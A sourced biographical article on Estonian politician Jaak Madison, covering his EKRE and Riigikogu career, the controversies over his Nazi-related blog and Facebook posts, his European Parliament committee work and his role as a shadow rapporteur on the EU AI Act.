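# Jaak Madison: political career from EKRE to the Centre Party

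## Entry into politics and the Riigikogu, 2013–2019

Jaak Madison (born 22 April 1991) is an Estonian politician who has sat in the European Parliament since July 2019. He joined the nationalist Conservative People's Party of Estonia (EKRE) in 2013 and represented it in the Riigikogu, Estonia's national parliament, from March 2015 to June 2019. He left EKRE in June 2024 and joined the Centre Party two months later. He was one of its deputy chairs by the time of an interview with ERR News (*MEP*), the English-language service of Estonia's public broadcaster. He completed a law degree at the University of Tartu in 2023, while serving in the European Parliament.

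### Parliaments and parties

The Riigikogu is a single chamber of 101 members, elected every four years in 12 districts. The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, describes three rounds of counting. In the first, a candidate whose own votes reach the district quota (valid votes divided by seats) wins a "personal mandate". The second round gives district mandates to the party lists, and the third distributes the remaining seats among the parties nationally as compensation mandates. Lists are open in the first two rounds, so votes for individual candidates matter, and a candidate needs at least a tenth of a quota to win a seat in either round.

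Standing committees prepare most of the Riigikogu's business. The Riigikogu's board divides committee seats among the factions (party groups) so that each committee reflects the balance of the whole chamber. Members may sit on only one standing committee, but they may also join the European Union Affairs Committee.

When Madison entered national politics, four parties dominated Estonia. *The parliamentary elections in Estonia* (2015), published by OSW, a Warsaw research centre on eastern Europe, described the governing Reform Party as liberal, market-oriented and pro-Western. The Centre Party was to its left on economic questions and drew the votes of about 70% of Russian speakers. The two smaller parties were the Social Democrats and the conservative Pro Patria and Res Publica Union (IRL, later Isamaa).

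EKRE was formed in 2012, when nationalists who had campaigned to remove a Soviet monument from central Tallinn merged into the People's Union, an agrarian party whose founders included former communists. *Eesti Konservatiivne Rahvaerakond*, a party profile published by ID Group, the European Parliament group that EKRE later joined, describes it as national conservative and lists the nation state and traditional values as its principles. Observers disagreed about how far right it was. In ERR News' *EKRE-type parties exists in parliaments across Europe, say analysts*, the Tartu political scientist Andres Kasekamp compared it with the True Finns and the Sweden Democrats. Aro Velmet, then a doctoral student at New York University, called its members right-wing radicals but did not consider the party as a whole fascist, because it had no leader cult and did not glorify programmatic violence, and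 its leaders had distanced themselves from totalitarian regimes.

Voters in European Parliament elections choose among national parties, but MEPs sit in political groups, alliances of parties from several countries. A group needs at least 23 members from at least a quarter of the EU's member states, and Parliament allocates posts, speaking time and legislative files through the groups. Estonia has seven MEPs. Madison sat with Identity and Democracy (ID), a group of right-wing nationalist parties, until July 2024, then joined the European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR).

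Committees also do the detailed work on legislation in the European Parliament. Full members vote, while substitutes may attend and speak but vote only in place of an absent full member from the same political group. For each proposal, the committee chooses a rapporteur, the MEP who drafts the Parliament's text and leads its negotiations. Every other group can appoint a shadow rapporteur to follow the proposal and negotiate for the group. How much shadow rapporteurs achieve depends on whether the other groups need their votes.

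### From Albu to the Constitutional Committee

Madison joined EKRE in 2013 and became a councillor that year in Albu, a rural municipality in Järva County. On 1 March 2015, aged 23, he won a seat in the Riigikogu with 1,883 votes in the district that covers Järva and Viljandi counties. EKRE took 8.1% of the national vote and seven seats, its first as a party. Estonians cast about 578,000 ballots, according to Wikipedia's *2015 Estonian parliamentary election*, or some 5,700 per seat. Madison's personal vote was about a third of that, so he owed his seat largely to votes for other EKRE candidates.

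According to the ID Group, Madison served for four years as vice-chair of the Riigikogu's European Union Affairs Committee. The committee gives the government its mandate on proposed EU laws and on Estonia's line at meetings of the Council, where national ministers negotiate. Its positions bind the government, according to a parliamentary press release in NordenBladet, *European Union Affairs Committee elected Chair and Deputy Chair*. Minutes from the Riigikogu (2015) list Madison among those present at a meeting on 12 November 2015, to which the committee had invited the foreign minister, Marina Kaljurand, and officials who worked on EU foreign policy. The post gave a young opponent of European integration regular access to ministers and a vote on their instructions, but EKRE, with seven seats in the chamber, could not decide those instructions by itself.

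Madison also rose within the party. ERR News' *EKRE congress confirms Helme, wants new EU referendum* reported that an EKRE congress in April 2017 elected him deputy chairman alongside Martin Helme and Henn Põlluaas, and that Martin's father, Mart Helme, remained chairman with 389 of 403 votes. Later that year Madison became a city councillor in Viljandi. At another congress, held while EKRE still had seven seats, he kept his party post with 287 votes, behind Martin Helme (365) and ahead of Põlluaas (257), according to ERR News' *Mart Helme re-elected EKRE chairman*.

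In the Riigikogu election of 3 March 2019, Madison won 5,612 votes in Järva and Viljandi counties, almost three times his 2015 total and two thirds of all EKRE votes there. The district quota was 5,349.71, according to results from Valimised.ee (2019), the state elections website, so this time he won a seat without help from the party list. Only the Reform Party's Jürgen Ligi won more votes in the district, with 6,069. Nationally, just 13 candidates reached a full quota, according to the seat list from Valimised.ee (2019), and three of them belonged to EKRE: Mart Helme, Põlluaas and Madison.

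After that election he chaired the Constitutional Committee, which handles legislation on the state's institutions, including the courts and elections, for about two months. Riigikogu's *Agenda, 13 May 2019* (2019) lists Madison to present three draft resolutions that week to set up select committees on state budget control, oversight of the security authorities, and corruption. It also lists him to report on the appointment of Kaupo Paal to the Supreme Court, which the chief justice had proposed. He remained on the European Union Affairs Committee during this time, now as an ordinary member, according to ERR News' *Anneli Ott made Riigikogu EU affairs standing committee chair*.

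### The blog post on Nazi Germany

Madison became known nationally before he took his seat. In early March 2015 the Estonian press found an old post on his blog about the economy of Nazi Germany. He had written that no form of government was perfect, democracy included, and that the regime's "strict" order had pulled Germany out of a desperate position and made it one of Europe's strongest powers within a few years. He conceded that this rise had depended mainly on the arms industry. He acknowledged the concentration and labour camps but referred flippantly to the gas chambers, and wrote that he did not seek to justify mass murder. He also described fascism as an ideology with "positive and necessary nuances to preserve the nation state", as translated in *Estonian radical MEP calls for a “final solution” against immigrants in Europe*, an Estonian World article about a later controversy.

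Sources usually date the post to January 2012. *Extremists in Parliament?*, a March 2015 ERR News commentary, dated it to 2010 but gave Madison's age then as 20, which fits only the later date.

Prime Minister Taavi Rõivas, leader of the Reform Party, said he was saddened that a young politician would justify Nazism, and asked whether making light of crimes against humanity was EKRE's general position. The US embassy called Madison in for a conversation. EKRE's leaders at first dismissed the matter as a smear campaign. Madison stood by the argument, and the regional newspaper Sakala headlined its 3 March report with his view that no system of government is entirely bad.

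Rõivas refused to hold coalition talks with EKRE, which OSW attributed to the statement. The Reform Party instead met the Social Democrats, IRL and the Free Party on 6 March, according to The Baltic Times' *Estonian elections* (2015). The Free Party, also new to parliament, left the talks after nearly three weeks, and the other three parties signed an agreement on 8 April.

It is less clear whether the post kept EKRE out of government. The Reform Party had 30 seats and needed 51 for a majority. It could have reached 52 with the Social Democrats' 15 and EKRE's seven, but the coalition that Rõivas formed had 59 and did not need EKRE. The ERR News commentary also pointed to a motive, since the Reform Party stood to gain if a rival on the right started out isolated in parliament. It called the post "fairly innocuous" and blamed the media for the uproar. Velmet, by contrast, thought the press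 was right to report it, but that attention to Madison alone hid the real problem, because other EKRE members had expressed similar ideas.

Madison did not withdraw the argument in May 2019, when EKRE was in government and the European elections were days away. He told The Guardian that "pushing people to camps was wrong" but that unemployment in Nazi Germany had been low. His answer treated low unemployment as an achievement separate from the camps, although the post had tied the recovery to rearmament. Postimees, citing the Jerusalem Post, later reported that Israel's foreign ministry had refused to meet the European Parliament's human rights subcommittee because Madison, whom it accused of pro-Nazi views, was a member. The subcommittee's trip did not go ahead.

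### Europe, the border and immigration

The European Union was Madison's main subject throughout these years. In a statement on the Riigikogu's website in October 2016, he called a federal Europe a danger to nation states. In January 2019 he said that the EU should return to its original form, a union of sovereign states for trade and economic cooperation. By April 2019 he was arguing that federation had already begun, since member states lacked many features of independent countries. He also opposed the idea of an EU finance minister because he believed that budgets and immigration belonged to national governments.

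This was close to the party line, but the party went further by calling for a new referendum on Estonia's EU membership at the 2017 congress that made him deputy chairman. The congress's declaration, quoted in The Baltic Times' *EKRE* (2017), named the concentration of power in an "undemocratic European Commission" as a threat to Estonians' existence as a nation.

The lawyer Jüri Raidla made the opposite argument about survival in *Eesti rahvuslikud huvid vs. Euroopa föderalism* ("Estonian national interests versus European federalism"). He wrote that the danger for a small country is being alone, and that EU membership is the solution, above all for security. He nevertheless held that Estonia's present constitution rules out joining a federation. Neither man regarded a federal state as compatible with Estonia's existing order, so they disagreed mainly about whether the EU as it stood protected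 the country or weakened it. Most Estonians leaned towards Raidla's side. *The Rise of Right-Wing Populists in Estonia* (2019), from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, cited surveys from that year in which 69% of Estonians trusted the EU.

Madison's objection to majority voting followed from his view of sovereignty. Estonia can veto a proposal when the Council decides by unanimity. Under qualified majority voting, a proposal passes if it is backed by at least 55% of member states representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Madison argued in Postimees in May 2019 that this takes decisions away from small countries. The population requirement supports his argument, since Estonia has about 1.3 million people in a union of several hundred million, but Estonia counts as much as Germany towards the required number of states. Supporters of wider majority voting, including the European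 Commission at the time, replied that unanimity also lets any other government block common policies on which Estonia depends, such as sanctions against Russia.

In two pieces in Postimees in 2018, Madison argued that Estonia should withdraw its signature from its unratified border agreement with Russia and begin new talks based on the Treaty of Tartu, the 1920 peace in which Soviet Russia recognised Estonian independence. Under the agreement, according to OSW, Estonia would formally accept the loss of about 5% of its pre-war territory. Madison argued that if Estonia ratified the agreement as it stood, Russia could claim that the Tartu treaty had lost its force. Estonia bases its claim to be the same state as the pre-war republic partly on that treaty. Defenders of the agreement answered that it settles only the border line and does not affect the rest of the Tartu treaty. They also thought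 Russia was unlikely to negotiate over land it had controlled since the 1940s, so rejecting this agreement would in practice mean having none.

Madison preferred security cooperation with the other Baltic states, Poland, Hungary and the United States to defence projects led by France or Germany. He also wanted Estonia to support Estonians abroad regardless of the diplomatic consequences. In the magazine Diplomaatia in 2018, he said that Estonia should keep helping Estonians in Crimea despite the Russian occupation.

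Immigration was EKRE's best-known theme, and in January 2019 Madison argued against raising Estonia's immigration quota, mostly because of its effect on wages. Estonia limits the number of residence permits for people from outside the EU, and the limit was then roughly 1,300 a year. Madison saw no harm in keeping it that low because employers could already recruit freely within the EU. He said a higher quota would only bring in cheap labour and push down local pay. He was willing to exempt highly skilled workers who earned three times the average wage.

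In DW's *Far-right 'stoking fears' in Estonia* (2019), the political scientist Florian Hartleb accused EKRE of deliberately frightening voters with a refugee crisis that Estonia did not have. This is a fair objection to the party's campaign, but it does not address Madison's argument about wages, and Madison himself said in February 2019 that mass immigration did not affect Estonia. Employers answered him more directly, arguing that they could not fill their vacancies from within the EU and that a fixed quota held back firms that wanted to grow.

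Some residents of Estonia, mostly Russian speakers who had stayed after the Soviet Union collapsed, held an Estonian alien's passport and were citizens of no country. In April 2018 Madison suggested giving those who had lived in Estonia since 1991 five years to choose a citizenship. Anyone who had not become an Estonian citizen by then would lose the right of residence.

### EKRE enters government

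EKRE won 17.8% of the vote and 19 seats in the March 2019 election. BBC's *Estonia* noted that it had doubled its vote and finished third. The day after the election, Hartleb predicted that EKRE would stay out of government. This seemed reasonable because the Reform Party had won and did not want EKRE as a partner. Prime Minister Jüri Ratas, whose Centre Party had come second, then opened talks with EKRE. Freedom House, the American democracy organisation, considered that decision as important as the vote, because without it EKRE would have remained in opposition. The Foreign Policy Research Institute pointed to distrust among the former coalition partners and to the rivalry between Reform and Centre over the post of prime minister. It did not think the economy explained the change, because growth had averaged about 4% since 2016.

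Politicians inside the prospective coalition objected, among them Yana Toom and Raimond Kaljulaid of the Centre Party and Jüri Luik of Isamaa. Madison defended the talks on television. ERR News' *Madison* reports that he called the criticism a political provocation and said the parties were discussing programmes and principles, so individual opinions should not count for much.

Põlluaas became speaker of the Riigikogu on 4 April (Associated Press, 2019). Four days later the Centre Party, EKRE and Isamaa signed a coalition agreement. Together they held 56 of the 101 seats, according to *Estonia’s Risky Political Experiment* (2019), published by the Tallinn security think tank ICDS. When the government took office at the end of the month, EKRE received five ministries: the interior, finance, rural affairs, the environment, and foreign trade and information technology. Madison took none of them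 and remained in parliament as chair of the Constitutional Committee until he left for Brussels. He had won a seat in the European election of 26 May with 22,819 votes, according to the official results (Valimised.ee, 2019).

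## First term in the European Parliament, 2019–2024

EKRE's share of the vote fell from 17.8% in the Riigikogu election of March 2019 to 12.7% in the European election of 26 May, enough for one seat. Estonia votes as a single district in European elections, and a party's most popular candidate takes its first seat. Madison received 22,819 personal votes, more than half of EKRE's total, and became the party's first MEP. Turnout was low, at 37.3% in the preliminary figures from Valimised.ee. Estonia had six seats at the time and gained its seventh in early 2020, after the United Kingdom left the EU.

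### Identity and Democracy

Madison had shown before the election which allies he wanted in Brussels. *Dissecting Identity & Democracy, the EU's new far-right super group* (Rivera and Davis, 2019) lists him among the politicians at a rally in Milan on 18 May 2019, along with Matteo Salvini of Italy's League, Marine Le Pen of France's National Rally, Geert Wilders of the Dutch Party for Freedom and Jörg Meuthen of Alternative for Germany (AfD).

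ID grew out of this alliance. Le Pen unveiled it in 2019 as a union of Eurosceptics who wanted to devolve power, according to Reuters' *EU prosecutor's office investigates alleged misuse of funds by far-right lawmakers* (2025). The League and the National Rally were by far its largest members, and Marco Zanni of the League chaired it. AfD, the Freedom Party of Austria (FPÖ) and Belgium's Vlaams Belang were also members.

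EKRE's programme fitted the group well. ID Group described the party as wanting a "Europe of nation states" in which the Commission did not concentrate power in itself. Joining also gave Madison access to legislative files and helped the group reach the minimum number of countries it needed, which did not depend on how many members came from each country.

Madison also served as ID's treasurer. The Parliament gives each political group money for staff, research, events and publicity, usually €6 million to €7 million a year, according to DW's *Do EU structures enable far-right misuse of public money?* (2025). The groups manage this money themselves, and their leaders, particularly the financial officers and the secretary-general, are mainly responsible for it. Groups may give about 5% of the budget to outside organisations, but they may not fund national campaigns or donate to charities unconnected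 with EU work.

In July 2025, after ID had ceased to exist, several European media outlets published details of a leaked internal audit in which the Parliament's administration questioned at least €4.3 million of the group's spending. The roughly 80 items included donations to animal shelters, advertising in an Austrian newspaper close to the FPÖ, and contracts worth more than €3 million with two firms linked to Le Pen's allies. The European Public Prosecutor's Office opened a criminal investigation into ID's accounts that month. In October 2026 police searched offices in the Parliament's Brussels and Strasbourg buildings, as The Brussels Times' *Police search EU Parliament in former far-right group Identity & Democracy investigation* (2026) reported.

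Neither DW's account of the audit nor the complaint described in *Transparency International EU submits complaint to OLAF on Patriots Group Secretary General* (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2026) mentions Madison. Transparency International EU directed its complaint at Philip Claeys, the group's secretary-general, whom it held responsible for overseeing the budget. Claeys denied wrongdoing and said that an external auditor and the Parliament had approved the accounts every year. Madison was the group's treasurer, but that alone does not show that he approved any of the disputed payments.

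A smaller dispute over ID money did involve Madison directly. In 2025 Estonia's Political Parties Financing Surveillance Committee told him to return €14,900 to the group, according to ERR News' *Watchdog wants Estonian MEPs to return sums deemed illegal donations*. The money had paid for television advertising for his public meetings in April 2024. Estonian law bans political donations from legal entities, and the committee considered the meetings part of his re-election campaign. Madison replied that they concerned his work as an MEP, that he had cleared the advertising with ID for this reason, and that he was not yet an officially confirmed candidate. His defence was weakened by a video of one meeting, in which he urged the audience to join the party and win the elections. The committee made a similar demand of the Social Democrat MEP Marina Kaljurand over Women's Day greetings in newspapers,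 so it did not single out ID or Madison.

### Committees and legislative activity

Madison was a full member of the Foreign Affairs Committee throughout the term. He was a substitute on the Civil Liberties, Justice and Home Affairs Committee (LIBE) and on the Constitutional Affairs Committee, where he became a full member in May 2023. His places on the subcommittees for human rights and for security and defence changed over the five years. He also belonged to the delegation for relations with the United States.

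By June 2024, Parltrack, a database compiled from the Parliament's public records, listed 954 amendments, 105 plenary speeches, 42 written questions and 11 reports as shadow rapporteur for Madison. He was a shadow rapporteur on the AI Act, but most of his amendments concerned other subjects. Four proposals on migration accounted for 334 amendments, or about 35% of his total.

| Proposal | What it covered | Amendments |
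|---|---|---|
| Asylum and migration management | Which country handles an asylum claim, and how the others help | 204 |
| Crisis regulation | Exceptions to the usual asylum rules when arrivals surge | 53 |
| Screening | Identity, health and security checks after irregular border crossings | 44 |
| Return Directive | Removal of people who have no right to stay | 33 |

LIBE handled these proposals, and Madison was only a substitute there, so he often had no vote in the field where he was busiest by this measure. Parliament approved the first three proposals in April 2024 as part of a wider pact on migration and asylum. The revision of the Return Directive did not become law before the term ended.

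The total of 954 amendments is a poor guide to how much Madison did himself. MEPs from the same group often sign amendments together, and Parltrack credits each one to every signatory. Madison shared 553 of his, about 58%, with Harald Vilimsky of the FPÖ. Readers cannot tell from the count which MEP drafted an amendment, or whether an assistant did. Madison may have written many of the shared amendments, but he may also have signed texts prepared by Vilimsky's office.

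Amendments also differ greatly in substance. Parltrack's *11 Amendments of Jaak MADISON related to 2022/0031(COD)* (2022) includes two identical one-sentence entries from 8 April 2022 that reject the Commission's proposal to extend the EU's COVID-19 certificate, which recorded vaccinations, tests and recoveries. In a tally of amendments, they count as much as two separately drafted changes to asylum law. Parliament approved the extension that June, so neither entry affected the outcome.

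### Sovereignty, Hungary and hate speech

His amendments on constitutional questions followed the view of the EU that he had held in the Riigikogu. He wanted the European Parliament to have less power over national governments. In most fields only the Commission can propose EU legislation, but a report on which Madison was shadow rapporteur supported a wider right of initiative for Parliament, which would have increased that power. According to Parltrack, in September 2021 he proposed deleting a paragraph that gave special constitutional standing to the few procedures that Parliament can already start. He also wanted Parliament merely to note, rather than regret, that these procedures seldom succeeded. Parliament nevertheless called for a general right of initiative in June 2022.

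The same reasoning led him to defend Hungary. Parliament had started a procedure under Article 7 of the EU treaty, which allows the other governments to suspend a country's voting rights if it seriously and persistently breaches the Union's values. A draft committee opinion accused the Hungarian government of deliberate efforts to undermine those values. In one of 27 amendments listed by Parltrack, Madison proposed replacing this accusation with concern about "unfounded and politically motivated attacks" on countries that opposed a federal Europe.

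Supporters of the procedure objected specifically to what the Hungarian government had done to the courts and the constitution, which was a separate issue from whether it favoured a federal Europe. Madison's wording did not address that complaint. Parliament went further in September 2022, when it described Hungary as an "electoral autocracy", but the other member states' governments did not suspend Hungary's voting rights.

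Madison was also ID's shadow rapporteur on a report about making hate speech and hate crime EU crimes. The treaty lets the EU set minimum definitions and penalties for a short list of serious cross-border offences, such as terrorism and human trafficking. The Commission proposed adding hate speech and hate crime to that list. Madison wanted criminal law to remain national, which gave him a clear reason to oppose the proposal.

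He had already submitted 21 amendments to a report on racism in June 2022. According to Parltrack, one described the structural dimension of racism as "alleged". Another called left-wing, right-wing, antisemitic and Islamist ideologies serious problems that were "by no means prevalent", and added that the EU remained one of the world's most popular destinations for migrants. The last point is weak evidence about racism, since people also move for wages or safety.

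In January 2024 Parliament backed adding hate speech and hate crime to the list of EU crimes. The change also needed unanimous agreement in the Council, which it did not get during the term. As with Hungary, Madison's side lost in Parliament, but the Council did not act on Parliament's position.

This pattern was partly due to ID's isolation. The larger groups kept it from chairing committees from 2019 and could usually form majorities without it. Madison took part in negotiations as shadow rapporteur, but the other negotiators seldom needed ID's votes.

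### Russia

Madison differed from his group's leading parties on Russia. In The Baltic Times' *MEP-elect* (2019), he named Russia first among the sources of threats to Estonia's security, before Africa and the Middle East. The League and the FPÖ had signed cooperation agreements with Vladimir Putin's United Russia party, and the National Rally had borrowed about €9 million from a Russian-owned bank in 2014. These parties had less reason than EKRE to see Russia as an immediate danger, because none of their countries bordered it or had recently been under Soviet rule.

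Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 made the difference more important. Madison was shadow rapporteur on Parliament's recommendation for EU foreign policy after the invasion. Parltrack's *8 Amendments of Jaak MADISON related to 2022/0000(INI)* (2022) lists amendments, apparently to this text, that he proposed in the Foreign Affairs Committee on 6 May 2022. The draft called for qualified majority voting in parts of foreign policy. Madison wanted to "maintain" unanimity throughout foreign policy so that governments could decide according to their own national interests.

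Events that month supported the usual objection to the veto. Two days earlier the Commission had proposed an embargo on Russian oil, and Hungary was using the unanimity rule to hold it up. The governments agreed only at the end of May, after exempting oil delivered by pipeline. Madison's best answer was that Estonia might one day need the veto, perhaps against a settlement with Russia that larger countries favoured. Whether that justifies such delays and exemptions depends on how often Estonia expects to stand alone. On sanctions, it usually agreed with the majority.

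In another amendment, he asked for extraordinary financial help for companies damaged by the "Ukrainian crisis". This was closer to the concerns of the League and the National Rally, whose leaders complained that sanctions were hurting their own economies. It does not contradict his view of Russia, since a government can impose sanctions and still compensate the firms they harm.

Parliament continued to favour majority voting. In June 2022 it asked for a convention to revise the treaties and named sanctions as one area where unanimity should end. The national governments did not call the convention during the term, and unanimity remained the normal rule in foreign policy.

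Madison stayed in ID for two more years despite the disagreement. When its main parties moved to a new group in July 2024, he said he and they were "in two completely different worlds" on Russia, the news site Via Baltica reported, citing ERR. He had accepted that difference for five years while agreeing with them about immigration and federalism.

### The August 2019 post

A month after taking his seat, Madison caused a new controversy over Nazi language. On 1 August 2019 he shared an article on Facebook about a killing in Stuttgart by a Syrian immigrant, with a sarcastic comment about tolerance that ended in German, "Die endgültige Lösung ist erforderlich". Estonian World translated this as "the final solution is required" and identified the phrase as the Nazi euphemism for the murder of Europe's Jews.

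Enn Eesmaa, who chaired the Riigikogu's foreign affairs committee and belonged to the Centre Party, which governed in coalition with EKRE, condemned the post. He said that such a term was wrong in any context, whether Madison had used it intentionally or not, and that an MEP's words affected how people saw Estonia as a whole. Prime Minister Jüri Ratas and EKRE's leaders had not commented by the time Estonian World published its article.

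Madison replied on 2 August that he wanted a "definitive solution to the migration crisis", meaning a sealed external border and the return of all illegal migrants, not concentration camps or the Holocaust. He did not withdraw the phrase and called his critics "extreme left".

His explanation is linguistically possible. The best-known Nazi term was *Endlösung*, and *endgültige Lösung* can also mean a definitive solution in ordinary German. But Madison chose to write this one sentence in German, about immigrants in Germany, four years after the uproar over his blog post on the Nazi economy. He had good reason to expect readers to notice the similarity. The measures he listed were severe border policies and did not include violence, so the evidence supports a charge of provocation better than a claim that he was proposing mass murder.

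### The cancelled visit to Israel

The blog post and the Facebook comment came up again in July 2022, when Israel's foreign ministry refused to meet Parliament's Subcommittee on Human Rights because of Madison. The subcommittee had planned to visit Israel and the Palestinian territories from 17 to 21 July, with him in the delegation. The trip had been cancelled by the night of 14 July, according to The Jerusalem Post (2022). The ministry said the next day that it would not hold official meetings with MEPs whose opinions were "inspired by the Nazi worldview", and that the subcommittee's chair had decided to cancel.

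The delegation's programme also caused conflict. The delegation, led by the Belgian socialist Maria Arena, had planned to visit Marwan Barghouti, a Palestinian leader serving five life sentences in an Israeli prison for deadly attacks, but Israel refused permission. It also planned to meet six Palestinian organisations that Israel had designated as terrorist. Nine EU countries rejected that designation the same week.

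Karol Karski, a Polish MEP who was due to travel for the ECR group, had already demanded changes to the programme. In the ECR Group's *Prof Karol Karski*, he welcomed the cancellation because of the planned meetings and did not mention Madison. Israel may therefore have had more than one reason to be glad the visit was cancelled. But it objected explicitly to Madison, and the ministry repeated the objection in public.

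Madison said that he was not a Nazi sympathiser and had repeatedly supported Israel's right to defend itself. In The Baltic Times' *Israel rejects plan for Europarlt subcommittee visit over Estonian MEP's alleged views* (2022), he pointed out that he had written the blog post before he held any elected office, and declined to discuss it again. He found it strange that Israel had known the delegation's membership for a year but had objected only four days before departure. His question about the timing was fair, but it had no bearing on what he had written. The age of the blog post was a stronger point, but it did not apply to the Facebook comment, which he had made as an MEP.

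He also raised the matter with the EU's foreign policy chief, Josep Borrell. Madison (2022), in *Cancellation of the visit of Parliament's Subcommittee on Human Rights*, complained that Israel had told the EU's ambassador of its refusal by telephone, without sending a diplomatic note or notifying Parliament's president. He asked how the EU's diplomatic service protected the reputation of MEPs whom other countries turned away. He also asked whether the service had known that Arena wanted to visit Barghouti, whom he called a terrorist.

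## Shadow rapporteur on the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act

Madison was also one of ID's two shadow rapporteurs on the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act). The Commission proposed it in April 2021, and Parliament and the Council reached a deal in December 2023. It entered into force in August 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. Madison voted for the final text, but there is little evidence of what he contributed to it or thought of its main provisions.

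### What the Act does

The Act regulates most AI systems according to how they are used. It bans a few uses, including social scoring (rating people by their behaviour and then treating them worse for it) and systems that manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities. It also bans software that infers emotions at work or in school, except for medical or safety reasons.

A longer list of uses counts as high-risk, including ranking job applicants, marking exams, assessing creditworthiness and helping officials examine asylum applications. Companies may sell systems for these uses, but must first assess the risks, check the quality of the training data, keep technical records and make sure a person can oversee the system. Most other AI systems face few obligations or none. The Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

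The Act sets separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks and underlie products such as ChatGPT. Their developers must document how they built the models and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test for serious risks and reduce them. The Commission's original proposal had no chapter on these models. Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat and one of Parliament's two rapporteurs, listed the new chapter among Parliament's main changes.

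Two committees handled the proposal because it had two legal bases. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), the resolution that approved the law, cites Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which covers the single market, and Article 16, which covers personal data. The Act treats AI systems largely as products sold across borders, which the Committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection handles. It also limits how police and border authorities may use them, which falls under LIBE. The two committees therefore worked under a joint procedure, with a rapporteur from each, a single report and a single vote. Benifei came from the Internal Market Committee and Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, from LIBE. Five other committees gave opinions.

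### Madison's part in the negotiations

ID's other shadow rapporteur was Jean-Lin Lacapelle of France's National Rally. Parltrack's *Shadow reports of Jaak MADISON related to 2021/0106(COD)* and *Shadow reports of Jean-Lin LACAPELLE* both list the joint report, but neither shows how the work was divided between the two men. Madison sat on LIBE but not on the Internal Market Committee, so he probably followed the proposal for LIBE and Lacapelle for the Internal Market Committee.

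Parltrack lists only the shadow report for Madison on the AI Act, and none of the about 3,300 amendments that MEPs tabled to the proposal. He tabled many amendments on asylum, which suggests that he or his office put more effort into migration.

Madison may have contributed to the AI Act without putting his name to an amendment, because shadow rapporteurs do much of their work in closed meetings, where they merge rival amendments into compromises that the groups then support together. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green who took part, said the negotiations took a year and a half and "hundreds of hours". But ID's isolation gave Madison little leverage in these meetings.

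Madison did not take part in the plenary debate of 13 June 2023, the day before Parliament adopted its negotiating position. The European Parliament's full transcript, *Législation sur l’intelligence artificielle (débat)* (2023), contains no speech or written statement by him. Lacapelle did not speak either. Several other groups sent their negotiators, including van Sparrentak for the Greens and Kosma Złotowski for ECR, but ID's main speaker was Anders Vistisen of the Danish People's Party.

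Vistisen was open to regulation, particularly to protect children and deal with deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings. He worried most about freedom of speech. He argued that earlier EU rules for technology companies had led them to censor their users, and wanted the new law to put fundamental rights above the regulation of business.

Two other ID members spoke. Philippe Olivier of the National Rally supported regulation but thought it was not enough, because Europe had fallen behind in every major technology of the past 30 years and was becoming dependent on others. Alessandro Panza of Italy's League, a frequent critic of the Commission, said it had taken the right path this time but warned against burdening small companies with paperwork. None of the three objected to the EU regulating AI at all, although their group usually wanted to return powers to national governments.

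### The dispute over live facial recognition

The main conflict in plenary was over live facial recognition in public places. Even when police are looking for one person, the software has to capture the face of everyone who passes a camera, convert it into a numerical template and compare it with the templates on a watch list.

The Commission had proposed to ban police use of this technology with three exceptions: searching for missing children and other victims of crime, preventing terrorist attacks, and finding suspects of serious crimes. The committees removed the exceptions. Under their text, police could still search recorded footage after a serious crime, with a judge's approval.

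The centre-right European People's Party (EPP), the largest group in Parliament, wanted to restore exceptions. Biometric Update's *Everyone has an opinion about AI policies and regulations*, citing the news site Euractiv, reported that the four main groups had agreed in April not to table amendments in plenary but allowed the EPP some flexibility on this subject. The other groups accused the EPP of breaking the deal, but an EPP representative replied that the flexibility included the right to table amendments.

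Jeroen Lenaers, a Dutch EPP member, argued in the debate that speed could save lives. He said that 76% of abducted children who are killed die within three hours of disappearing. The figure is a strong reason to search quickly, but it does not show that facial recognition finds children faster than other methods.

Patrick Breyer, a German member of the Pirate Party, replied that live biometric surveillance had never found a terrorist or prevented an attack, and that up to 99% of its alerts pointed to innocent people. The share can be that high even when the software is quite accurate. If 100,000 people pass a camera, one of them is on the watch list, and the system wrongly matches one innocent person in 1,000, it will produce about 100 false alerts and at most one correct one.

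Breyer also thought that the exceptions would defeat the ban, because courts always have warrants out for thousands of people, so police could justify running the cameras permanently. The EPP responded by proposing to require a judge's permission and limit each use. These conditions could restrict where and when police used the system, but it would still scan everyone who walked past while it was on.

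The question divided the right as well. Rob Rooken, a Dutch member of ECR, opposed any exceptions because he expected governments to keep widening them. In ID, Panza urged colleagues not to be afraid of using AI to prevent terrorism. The AfD's members were more suspicious of the police. In *AI*, an article on the German MEP's website, Anderson (2024) asked what would stop the police from using biometric surveillance to search the whole population instead of specific criminals.

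The liberal Estonian MEP Andrus Ansip submitted a statement against a total ban and wanted courts to be able to allow live facial recognition for especially serious crimes. He argued that nobody in Europe would develop a technology they had no prospect of using.

Madison's views on other subjects do not show which side he took. He wanted strict controls at the EU's external border, which could be a reason to favour biometric systems. But he had also proposed rejecting the extension of the COVID-19 certificate, which could suggest that he distrusted state checks and data collection. Opponents of the certificate also objected to travel restrictions and pressure to get vaccinated, and his one-sentence rejection does not show which of these concerns he shared.

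Parliament rejected the EPP's proposal on 14 June, as The European Conservative's *Biometric Surveillance Ban Upheld as EU Parliament Adopts AI Act* reported. The exceptions returned during negotiations with the Council, so the EPP got much of what it wanted. Under the final law, police may use live facial recognition to search for certain victims and missing people, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, and to find suspects in listed serious crimes. They normally need prior permission from a court or an independent authority, and each country must decide in its own legislation whether to allow such use.

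### The votes

Parliament voted on the Act at four main stages.

| Date | Who voted, and on what | For | Against | Abstained | Madison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 May 2023 | Committees, on their report | 83 | 7 | 12 | Did not vote |
| 14 June 2023 | Plenary, on Parliament's negotiating position | 499 | 28 | 93 | Not established |
| 13 February 2024 | Committees, on the deal with the Council | 71 | 8 | 7 | Not established |
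| 13 March 2024 | Plenary, on the final text | 523 | 46 | 49 | For |

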